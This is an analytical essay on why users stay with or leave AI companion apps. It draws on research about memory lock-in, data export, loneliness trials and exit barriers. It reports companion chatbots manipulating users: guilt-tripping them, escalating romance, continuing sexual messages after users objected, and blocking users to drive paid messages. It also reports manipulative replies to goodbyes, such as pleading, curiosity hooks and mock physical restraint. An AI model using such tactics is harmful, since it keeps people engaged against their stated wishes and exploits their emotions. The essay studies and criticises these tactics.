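Some people also belong to a community of users. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) sorted about 2,000 discussions from the same Reddit community by topic. In 204 of them, members were introducing their companions or welcoming newcomers. Interviewees said that such groups made them feel less alone. A person who gave up their companion might lose those friends too, but nobody seems to have measured how many people stay for that reason.

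### Investment and sunk cost

It can make sense for users to count some of what they have invested when deciding whether to stay, though this is easily mistaken for the sunk-cost error, which means letting money or effort that is already gone decide what to do next. Dana, the invented user from the earlier examples, has paid ten dollars a month for two years, or $240. She can't recover it whether she stays or leaves, so staying in order not to waste it would be a mistake. But it makes sense for her to count her companion's record of her family, because she will use it tomorrow only if she stays.

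Rusbult's questionnaire doesn't separate money already spent from what a user would lose by leaving. Someone could agree that they have put in a great deal that they "would lose" while thinking of the $240, the record or both, so a high score for investment size doesn't show that a user is reasoning badly. A copy of the record would spare Dana a real loss, but it wouldn't help someone who can't bear to have wasted the money.

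Streaks work mostly through the sunk cost fallacy. A streak counter shows how many days in a row someone has opened an app, and it resets to zero after a missed day. A long streak doesn't make the conversation on day 400 any better, but it gives the user something to lose by skipping a day. Unless the app rewards streaks, they lose only the number. Some people do like streaks as a way to keep up a habit they want, such as writing about their day.

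### Useful memory and locked memory

Memory affects two terms of the investment model. It makes the companion better, which raises satisfaction, and it makes a replacement worse by comparison, so the user loses more by leaving. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites a two-month study in which companion robots for children were more engaging when they had persistent memory.

The memory is an investment that improves the service, but users' inability to take it with them is a barrier to exit. If the company added a button that gave users a complete and usable copy of the memory, conversations would be exactly as good as before, but leaving would be easier.

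A company may have reasons other than trapping users for not offering an export button. Exports take engineering work, a file of private information can be leaked or stolen, and a record built for one model may be of little use to another. These reasons are weaker when the app already shows users a plain list of what it has stored about them.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that the imbalance in memory between users and AI companions matters even if a company never exploits it. Two people who have known each other for years both forget most of what they said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. With an AI companion, only the user forgets, and they may need the company's help to reconstruct the history. Dorri and Zwick propose giving users equal access to the records and designing systems to forget. Their paper is conceptual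 and offers propositions to test, but no data.

Makers of general chatbots treat memory locked in a competitor's product as a commercial problem. Android Authority reported that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep its memory of them and their chat history, and that Google had built an import tool to get around this. In *Make the switch* (2026), Google promises to bring over a person's preferences, relationships and personal context from other AI apps. Claude has a similar feature that works by copy and paste, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*.

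Companies have more reason to build import tools, which bring in customers, than good export tools, which mainly help customers leave. Governments can require export tools. Since July 15, 2026, Chinese rules have required providers of companion services to let users copy their chat histories. But *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules don't specify a format that another service could read.

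### Designs that get users to put in more

Customizing a companion brings it closer to what the user wants, but also gives the user more to lose. How much they could take with them depends on how they customized it. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed wrote their companion's traits into its instructions, which they can reuse. Others preferred to "discover" a personality over months of conversation and even let the chatbot choose its own name. They would have to work out a description of that personality from old chats.

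Spending can reflect satisfaction. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) quotes a 20-year-old man who thought the $40 he paid was worth it because talking to his companion about his autism and his family helped his mental health. An upgrade that a user buys because they enjoy the product is hard to object to, even if it gives them another reason to stay.

The more troubling designs work through the companion's own messages. Chen and Hiniker focused on these messages in a study of 16 young adults, apparently the same participants as in their study of how these relationships develop. Thirteen shared excerpts from their chats, mostly in answer to diary prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation, so the researchers could read some of the messages themselves instead of relying on what people remembered.

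Several companions escalated the relationship. One chatbot wrote an essay on a topic it had been discussing with a woman and thanked "my human partner" in it. She asked what that meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes. Another woman's companion more or less proposed to her at a playground in their role play. Escalation increases investment because an engagement comes with promises and plans that a casual chat doesn't have. Some advances were unwelcome, and both the second woman and another participant complained that sexual messages continued after they had objected.

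Companions also prompted users to put effort into the relationship by caring for and reassuring them. A 20-year-old woman who used Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app, told her companion every morning that she loved him, and the replies kept questioning whether she really did or was only using him. A man who told ChatGPT he was tired of studying got a reply questioning whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to ask about its worries.

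Such requests may affect people even when they know the companion is software. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labeled as relevant to teenagers. They found guilt and a sense of obligation among users who knew their companion was artificial. They had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't show how common such guilt is.

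The clearest link between investment and revenue came from a 23-year-old woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO. Her AI boyfriend used to block her during arguments, and she had to coax him back. She quickly used up her daily free messages during these arguments and then had to pay for more.

Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study found a companion more authentic when it disagreed with them, and counted being "called out" by it as a milestone, so a companion that argues isn't necessarily a bad product. The quarrels on BIMOBIMO are suspicious because users pay for extra messages, whereas the same argument under a flat subscription with unlimited messages would bring in no extra money.

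Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users" and class these tactics as relationship-based deceptive patterns. Their evidence is clearer about what the messages did than about why the products generated them. The 16 participants used 14 different products, some had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. The study gives only one detailed example of quarrels that led to a paywall. The researchers had no company documents and didn't compare paying users with non-paying ones. Language models learn from human writing, which often depicts jealous lovers, so a model could produce these messages without anyone at the company asking for them. The most extreme example, a suicide threat, came from a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book.

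### Taking a companion to another platform

Lee and colleagues studied people who try to keep a companion whatever the company does. Between October and December 2025 they interviewed 13 people, surveyed others and collected 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit community. Most of the interviewees had a companion on ChatGPT. None had set out to find a partner, and several had started with job applications or creative writing.

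These users put a lot of work into preserving their companions. Many used services such as Google Docs to keep memory documents, which recorded facts about both partners and milestones in the relationship. They had to prune these regularly because a chatbot can only use a limited amount of text. Many also wrote custom instructions, which the chatbot takes into account in every conversation. After an update, they repeated "anchor" phrases from earlier chats to bring back the familiar tone. One person kept a statement that the companion had written about what it was, in case they needed to "remind him".

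When none of this was enough, some users copied the documents and instructions to Claude, Grok, Gemini or another service, and one used a local model. One user reported that the companion said the same things on Grok as on ChatGPT but was "maybe a little less poetic". Another had to accept that his companion would be a little different.

Every hour spent on a memory document strengthens a person's commitment to the companion by adding to what they have put into it. It also weakens their commitment to the company, because the document is in their own files and they would lose less by leaving. Some companions encouraged the move, and a few produced messages about being afraid of disappearing. A message that helps send a customer to a competitor is bad for business, which is another reason not to assume that a company planned every needy line.

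The study provides limited evidence about people who put little effort into their companions. Lee and colleagues recruited from companion communities and TikTok, where they were unlikely to reach people who had stopped using their companion. Of 502 survey responses, they kept only 43 after removing spam and poor-quality answers, and about four in five of those came from women.

Others found that the copy wasn't the same companion. Yuan and colleagues analyzed 89 posts and more than 3,000 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social network, from the months in 2026 when several Chinese companies were withdrawing user-made companions. Users reformatted their chat histories, rewrote prompts and tested what the new version could recall. One felt they had ended up with someone different. Another, who had talked to a companion for nearly three years, said that copying its memories and character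 wouldn't make it the same one. Users whose move went smoothly may have had less reason to post.

Whether a transfer can succeed depends partly on what someone thinks their companion is. The users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) believed that it had an essence separate from the platform, which they tried to carry over in character descriptions, chat logs and memory snapshots. The users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) were protesting against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. They believed the companion was the model itself, so even a complete export would have been no use to them.

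### When the work keeps getting undone

Investment doesn't always keep users in a relationship with a companion. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking users aged 21 to 34, most of whom had a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Many had seen a companion lose its personality or memory after an update or a fault. One man had written a character with an injured leg, and the character later forgot the injury, which ruined the scene for him.

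Several participants eventually left. One stopped using the Chinese app Xingye because a shy, platonic friend she had created became steadily more flirtatious, although she was supposedly the only person who could change its personality. Another gave up on AI relationships after her last AI boyfriend broke down. She found it tiring to train new ones "time and time again" and felt powerless.

Zhang and Xie connect this to Rusbult's model, suggesting that commitment weakens when people have invested heavily but get little stability or satisfaction in return. But a larger investment always raises commitment in Rusbult's equation. A simpler explanation is that the breakdown destroys the investment. Once an update has erased the personality, the user can no longer lose it by leaving. If an update wiped out three of Dana's four points of investment, her commitment would fall from 2 to −1 and she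 would leave. The effort of retraining would then stop her from starting again, with this company or any other.

On this reading, a company that relies on investment to keep its users has a strong reason to keep their companions stable. But Zhang and Xie didn't measure investment or commitment, and 25 interviews can't show how often people leave after a breakdown and how often they start rebuilding.

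### Rebuilding a two-year companion

Suppose Dana wants to move her companion to another app after talking to it on 730 evenings. At 40 messages an evening, their history contains 29,200 messages. Yuan and colleagues found that users judged whether a companion was still the same by its grasp of the shared past, its manner, its underlying technical features and an overall impression. Dana would need to recover as much of these as she can in the new app.

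| What Dana needs | Without an export | With a usable export |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about her life | A summary she writes from memory and old chats | The stored list, which she corrects and uploads |
| The shared history | Screenshots or copied text | A file that the new app can search |
| The personality | Any instructions she kept, then trial and error | Her settings and sample chats, then less trial and error |
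| The same model, voice and face | Only if the new app offers them | Only if the new app offers them |
| The sense that it is the same companion | Her own judgment after talking to it | Her own judgment after talking to it |

If six messages fit on a screen, copying everything by hand would take about 4,900 screenshots. At five seconds each, that is nearly seven hours, and the copy would be images, not text. Dana could save time by asking the companion to summarize itself and their history, as some of the RedNote users did, but the summary might omit details or include false ones.

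An export isn't always usable. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) notes that tools such as Google Takeout and Amazon's data export involve several steps and produce large files in mixed formats, with no guidance on what to do with them. Even Gemini's import tool, which was designed for switching, can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

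Dana would also need enough time. Some Chinese companies retired their companion features in the summer of 2026. ByteDance announced that users of its Doubao app could view and save their histories for three months after the July 15 shutdown, but according to Alibaba's notices, Qianwen users would lose access when the feature ended.

The investment model can show how much an export matters. Suppose Dana's investment of 4 consists of 1.5 for the memory, 1 for the personality, 1 for the feeling that this is the companion she has known for two years, and 0.5 for purchases and friends in the user community. Without an export, she would lose all of it by leaving, and her commitment is 2. If an export saves the memory, her investment falls to 2.5 and her commitment to 0.5, so she stays. She leaves only if the export also saves the personality, which lowers her commitment to −0.5.

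With these numbers, a right to download chat histories wouldn't be enough to free Dana. The personality might come back with practice, since Hwang and colleagues found that within about a month, users rated a new chatbot similarly to their own on many measures. But Dana can't know whether it will before she moves, and the new company could change its model too. Running a chatbot on her own computer would avoid the risk of a company changing it, though Yuan and colleagues point out that not everyone has the equipment or expertise.

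## Quality of alternatives: other people, other apps

Even a complete export would help Dana leave only if she had a better alternative, such as her two old friends, a new partner, a different app or evenings alone. A product can make these alternatives less appealing by being better at something she cares about, or by making them worse.

### Being better, and making the rest worse

The main advantage AI companions have over people is their availability. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. Its constant availability and the freedom from social judgment first attracted them. One interviewee in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimacy with chatbots, thought AI was better than real friends because "I need not consider AI's preferences".

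An AI companion that answers every message at three in the morning gives the user something no friend can. Strictly speaking, this raises satisfaction with the companion without lowering the quality of the alternatives, since the user's friends are as good as before and only look worse by comparison.

The alternatives themselves get worse if time with the companion replaces time with friends, if the companion discourages the user from seeing people, or if the user starts to expect things that no person can provide. If the company improves the companion enough to raise Dana's rewards by one point, her commitment rises from 2 to 3 and she is better off. If the companion instead stays the same but she keeps turning down her friends' invitations until they mostly stop asking, what they could offer her falls from 3 to 2, her alternative drops from 0 to −1, and her commitment again rises to 3.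 The company keeps a loyal customer in both cases, but in the second Dana enjoys the companion no more than before and has less to go back to.

It is roughly right to call the first fair competition and the second a harm, but the distinction fits some cases better than others.

Discouraging contact with other people is the easiest case to judge. A companion that belittles a user's family or acts jealous of their friends makes the alternatives look worse without improving anything. But a companion that warns a woman that her violent partner is dangerous also lowers her opinion of an alternative, and it is right to do so. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the message would still be good advice if nobody earned anything from the user staying with the companion.

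The time a companion takes up is harder to judge. Someone who talks to a companion instead of watching television hasn't lost any friends, but someone who skips a weekly dinner to do it might, even if both use the same product in the same way. A new boyfriend or a good novel also takes time from friends, and we don't usually call that a fault in the novel. Lost time is a drawback to weigh against the benefits. It looks more like a fault in the product if it is designed to cut into time with other people, for example by sending more messages on evenings when a user is out.

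The effect of AI companions on expectations of real partners is harder to judge. The interviewees in *The AI Amplifier Effect* often compared real partners with the ideal set by their AI. This helped some of them clarify how they felt about a real person, but a companion that always validates the user can make disagreement and compromise harder to tolerate. Chen and Hiniker also found mixed effects among the young adults they interviewed. Some reported higher expectations of partners or less interest in human romance, while others had learned social skills. It is reasonable to expect a partner to listen, and learning to expect this from a chatbot is arguably useful, but no human partner can meet the expectation of never being tired or busy.

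In the investment model, higher expectations have no net effect on commitment unless users raise their standards for people but not for the companion, or start to care more about what a companion does best, such as replying immediately.

An outsider could judge a jealous message by reading it, but to judge the effect on the user's time and expectations, they would have to find out what happened to the user's other relationships.

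### Other apps and other characters

A company can do little to make a competitor's app worse, and Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that other apps may be fairly good alternatives for anyone willing to start again.

Many users also have more than one companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users how many chatbots they felt at ease talking to about private matters, and the average answer was around two. The best alternative to a companion may therefore be another companion from the same company. A user who is tired of one character can start talking to another within a minute, without canceling anything. The company can keep a customer who isn't committed to any particular character, which is one reason to be careful about applying a theory of couples to a product that offers many characters.

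### A year on Character.AI

The same study is the best available evidence on whether companions displace human contact over a long period. Zhang and colleagues recruited 1,182 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them completed a second survey, and 108 of those said they had stopped.

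Both surveys measured three kinds of engagement. Interaction intensity combined time spent, the number of chatbots people confided in, and how much the chatbots were part of their routine. Companionship use meant using the chatbots mainly for company, and self-disclosure meant finding it easy to be open with them.

Of the three, only intensity predicted who would still be using chatbots a year later, with an odds ratio of 1.95. About 75% of those who answered the second survey were still users. If the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in intensity, that increase would raise a 75% chance of continuing to about 86%. The odds ratios for companionship use (1.03), self-disclosure (0.85) and how long people had used chatbots before the study (1.06) didn't reliably differ from 1, which would mean no effect.

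This fits poorly with a simple investment account. Rusbult's standard examples of investments include time and secrets, so people who had confided more or used the chatbots longer should have been more likely to stay.

The study doesn't refute the investment model. Its self-disclosure questions measured how easy people found it to open up, not how much they had told the chatbot. The intensity scale covered whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, which comes close to measuring what they would lose, and whether the chatbots were part of their daily routine, which sounds more like habit. Because Zhang and colleagues tested all three kinds of engagement together, intensity may also have absorbed some of what the other two would have predicted alone. Intensity was the one thing that did predict staying, but it mixes investment, attachment and habit, and the results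 don't show which of these mattered.

The second survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person during the past week. More intense chatbot users had spent less time with others (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who had spent more time with others reported higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02, the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being explained by in-person contact. The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people who were more engaged at the start had lower well-being because they stayed more engaged, and most of those indirect effects were −0.02 or −0.03.

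These effects are tiny. The well-being score was the average of six answers on a seven-point scale, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so an effect of −0.03 amounts to 0.04 points. Low in-person contact was linked slightly more strongly to being male (−0.22) than to intense chatbot use. A small effect can still matter when it reaches millions of people, but only if the chatbots cause it.

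The coefficients don't really support the claim in Zhang and colleagues' abstract that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link with well-being. For intensity, the link was −0.08 before they took in-person contact into account and −0.06 afterwards, so contact accounts for about a quarter of it. For companionship use and self-disclosure, contact accounts for about a third. Most of the link remained, although it was no longer statistically significant.

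Attrition is a serious problem too, since 63% of the original participants didn't return. Much of this had nothing to do with chatbots, because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific. But people who came back had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensely than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues could correct only for the differences they had measured, so the missing heavy users may still have been doing much better or much worse than those who returned.

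The largest problem is causation. The first survey didn't ask about in-person contact, so the study can't show that anyone's contact fell. Engagement at the start also had no direct link to well-being a year later once Zhang and colleagues accounted for current engagement and earlier well-being. They then estimated what people's use might have been at points between the two surveys, and the link to well-being was weaker the closer the estimate was to use at the start. This fits people talking to chatbots more when they feel bad, but it also fits an effect of chatbot use that fades quickly.

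Other observational studies share this difficulty. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an earlier survey led by the same researcher, in which the users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The blog concludes that confiding in an AI makes people worse off. But the survey measured everything at one time, and people in distress usually have more to confide, so the distress may have led to the confiding. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on a study led by Aalto University that covered two years, which also suggests that companions comfort people in the short term but may pull them away from important human relationships.

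### What the trials found

A randomized trial avoids the problem of who chooses to use a companion, because the researchers decide by chance who gets one.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments. In one, people spent a single session talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In a second experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness over seven days. People also underestimated how much it would help them.

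De Freitas and colleagues then compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the relief from loneliness than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. In a final experiment, they asked about loneliness only afterwards, in case asking twice had produced the result, and still found a benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* was published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026). Schoenberger's article about the paper cites a marketing scholar, not one of its authors, who called it the first rigorous causal evidence that companions can deliver "momentary relief from loneliness".

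Chatbots may relieve loneliness only momentarily. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with nearly 300 students in their first semester of university. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted every day with a chatbot built to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a private journal. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end. Those who used the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal.

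In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Participants completed four surveys, which asked about their relationships and included a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question measure of aspects of social health, such as a sense of belonging. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

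Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They suggest this may be cause for concern. But their main measure counted helpful and harmful impacts alike, so someone whose friendships had improved might also score high. The researchers randomized the trial but didn't assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so these findings are correlational.

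The three sets of results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt before and after a conversation, while the two longer trials used general questionnaires over several weeks. Someone can feel better after every chat and still be as lonely at the end of the month. The human partners differed as well. A stranger in a single session is only someone to talk to, but a fellow student who texts for two weeks might become a friend. (Other trials have measured dependence itself, which doesn't have to move with loneliness.)

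### Why a three-week trial and a one-year survey can disagree

One reason is the amount of use. The Replika trial involved ten minutes a day for 21 days, or three and a half hours in total. In the study of Character.AI users, the average self-reported daily use at the start fell between the options "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes". Half an hour a day is about 180 hours a year. Almost anyone can find ten minutes a day without giving up time with friends, so the Replika trial had little chance of detecting displacement even if heavier use does cause it.

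Participants in the trials also differed from people who seek out companions on their own. They chatted because a researcher had asked them to, and about six in ten of those in Guingrich and Graziano's trial were dating, married or living with a partner. If companions mainly displace human contact for people who are drawn to them and already have few friends, an average across all participants could hide that effect.

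The sample was also small. Comparing only the final scores of two groups of about 90 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The link between intensity and well-being in the one-year survey was 0.08. Detecting a difference that small in the same way would take about 4,900 people, or fewer than half as many if the analysis adjusted for how they felt at the start. So a result of "no significant effect" from 183 people is compatible with the full effect Zhang and colleagues estimated.

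The trials are too short and small to rule out a slow, slight effect, and the survey can't show that there is one. I would struggle to defend my own reading as more than a guess, so it is better to look at what else could explain the survey's results.

### Who turns to a companion in the first place

The investment model predicts that people with few alternatives will commit more readily to a companion. There is plenty of evidence that such people are overrepresented among users. The romances that Chen and Hiniker studied typically began with an unmet need, and De Freitas and colleagues cite a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student.

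A woman who moves to a new city between the two surveys might see her friends less, feel worse and talk to her companion more. She would then fit the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in the Character.AI study, high engagement with little in-person contact and low well-being, although the companion caused none of it. An illness, a breakup or losing a job could do the same. Adjusting for her well-being in the first survey wouldn't help, because the move came later. The effects are so small that relatively few such people could produce the whole result.

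The companion might even be helping her. If she would have felt worse without it, the users with the lowest well-being could lose the most if their companions were taken away. In that case, a regulator who read the survey as proof of harm and restricted companions for isolated people would hurt the people the rule was meant to protect.

This reply could explain everything in the survey, but it doesn't rule out displacement. The student trial assigned conversation partners at random, and texting a stranger helped with loneliness in a way the chatbot didn't. If an evening with a companion replaces an evening with a person, a lonely user probably loses some of that benefit. De Freitas and colleagues also note that loneliness motivates people to look for company, and a companion that relieves the feeling each night might weaken that motivation. The woman who moved could have started talking to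 her companion because she had no friends nearby, then made fewer friends over the next year because she spent her evenings with it. Asking about in-person contact in every survey from the beginning would help show which change came first.

Some evidence also suggests that having few alternatives doesn't fully explain why people use companions. According to PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, an American survey found that people in committed relationships were more likely than single people to use romantic chatbots. However, people with partners can still be lonely or have no one to talk to.

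### Companions alongside a human partner

For someone with a human partner, the companion is itself an alternative to that partner. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Of these, 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acted as a romantic partner. Among those who used romantic companions, 68% believed using them enhanced their human relationships, but 54% said it replaced specific ones.

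The publishers have a declared interest in the subject. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University says its work "fortifies the key institutions of family, religion, and constitutional government", and the Institute for Family Studies says its mission is to strengthen marriage and family life and advance the welfare of children. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to separate them from the interpretation, in which relationships with AI are "counterfeit".

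Willoughby and colleagues compared the 9% of participants who often both chatted and role-played with a romantic companion with everyone else. After adjusting for age, education, religious attendance and a few other things, they estimated these chances of having a high-quality relationship with the human partner:

| Measure of the human relationship | Frequent companion users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
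| Highly stable | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| Highly satisfying | 57% | 49% |

The report says that frequent use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%. That figure matches the drop in the odds, but the probability fell by about a third, from 42% to 28%. The higher satisfaction came only from satisfaction with physical intimacy.

Willoughby and colleagues call the combination of higher satisfaction and lower stability a paradox. The investment model offers a simple explanation, since a better alternative lowers commitment to a partner even if satisfaction stays the same. But people who are already thinking of leaving may look for comfort elsewhere, which would produce the same figures. Participants were surveyed only once and rated the stability of their own relationships, so nobody knows how many of these couples later separated. According to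 one heading in the summary, companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but according to the text below it, the direction of causation is unclear.

A discrepancy also makes the report's more striking figures harder to use. The summary says that 50% of companion users wished their partner would behave more like their AI, while the main text gives 60% for frequent users. Either figure would suggest that many of these users compare their partner with their AI. Neither shows whether what they wanted was unreasonable, and some may have wanted a partner who listens.

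### Products that improve the alternatives

A companion can also make other people a better alternative. One interviewee in *The AI Amplifier Effect* said that their relationship with a real partner improved after the AI relieved some emotional stress. Petrova (2026), in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*, describes a more deliberate attempt, in which men practiced romantic skills with an AI under therapists' guidance. Over three months, those who completed the program reported less loneliness and less general and sexual distress. These results cover only the men who finished, so they may overstate the program's benefits, and they don't show that anyone found a partner.

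Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions to support contact between people, for instance by joining a conversation or shared activity with the user's family or friends. A company paid by subscription has a weak incentive to do this well. If Dana's companion encouraged her to accept her friends' invitations and what her friends offered her rose from 3 to 6, her alternative would be worth 3 and her commitment would fall from 2 to −1. She would cancel, and the company would lose ten dollars a month.

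## Barriers to exit: goodbyes, cancellation and deletion

Even if Dana's friends became the better option and her commitment fell below zero, she would still have to go through with leaving. Leaving an AI companion can mean ending a conversation, canceling the subscription, or ending the relationship for good, usually by deleting the companion or the whole account. Doing one of these doesn't accomplish the others. People who say goodnight are usually back the next day, people who cancel can often keep talking on a free plan, and removing an app from a phone doesn't normally stop the payments.

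| Exit | What can get in the way | What the company gains from a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | Replies that plead or tease, constant follow-up questions, pop-ups offering other characters | More messages and more advertisements seen |
| Canceling a subscription | Unclear instructions, unspent in-app currency, a companion that asks for reasons | Another month's payment |
| Ending the relationship | Pleas to stay, waiting periods, messages that call the user back, memory that can't be exported | A user who may pay again |

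Rusbult's equation has no separate term for obstacles like these, but Dana's example can include one. When an export saved both the memory and the personality, her commitment was −0.5 and she left. Suppose leaving would also cause her trouble and guilt that count for 1 point. She would then leave only if her commitment fell below −1, so she stays, and the company has kept her without giving her anything.

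The best evidence by far is about the smallest of the three exits, ending a session.

### Do people say goodbye to a chatbot?

Users can close an app without saying goodbye, and a company can respond to a goodbye only if they say one. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, therefore began by searching old conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot; 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a recent companion app for well-being; and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

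Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That is plausible, but the goodbyes could also partly explain the length, since a conversation gets longer when someone says goodbye and then stays.

### What the apps reply

For the next study, the researchers audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

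In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37%) were manipulative. (The figure was 43% in the abstract of the paper's first version.) The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas called the overall figure "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated" in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

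A manipulative farewell is a reply to a goodbye that uses guilt, curiosity, pressure or mock restraint to keep the user talking. The researchers sorted the ones they found into six tactics:

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
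| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user can't go without permission | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | Another question about the earlier topic | 3% |

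The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. I'll call the fourth tactic a curiosity hook because it works through curiosity.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not that users would call all these replies manipulative. A host might say "You're leaving already?" to any departing guest. The setup may also have invited that reply, because GPT-4o was instructed to ask follow-up questions, so each companion was talking to a user who seemed keen and then left abruptly.

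Who wrote the characters matters too. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from popular characters, and possessive characters may be popular with users of those apps. Replika's 31% is harder to explain that way, because the company supplies the companion.

Flourish's rate of zero shows that a companion app can let users leave. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company formally committed to a public purpose, and sold no premium add-ons at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with the other apps as a sign that a company's aims influence how its product behaves. But Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in many ways, including what people talk to it about. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates while Chai had the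 lowest of the five other apps.

### Do manipulative farewells work?

The researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to choose one of three goodbyes to send. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply to be either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics (they didn't test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then end the conversation with a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

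| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further words | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly farewell on every measure. The curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked best. According to the abstract, manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, though the average message counts give nearly 16. But the starting point was very low, and the hook kept people about 82 seconds longer than the friendly farewell did.

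If Dana says goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of her 730 conversations, and 37% of the replies are manipulative, she will have received roughly 30 to 60 manipulative farewells in two years. Even if every one were a curiosity hook and she always reacted like the average participant, she would have lost only about 40 to 90 minutes in total. The lost time is therefore a weak reason to object to these replies. A better reason is that they get people to do something they had just said they didn't want to do.

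Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which of these feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer after the curiosity hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people typing a quick retort and leaving. Feeling entertained or guilty did not explain any of the extra engagement.

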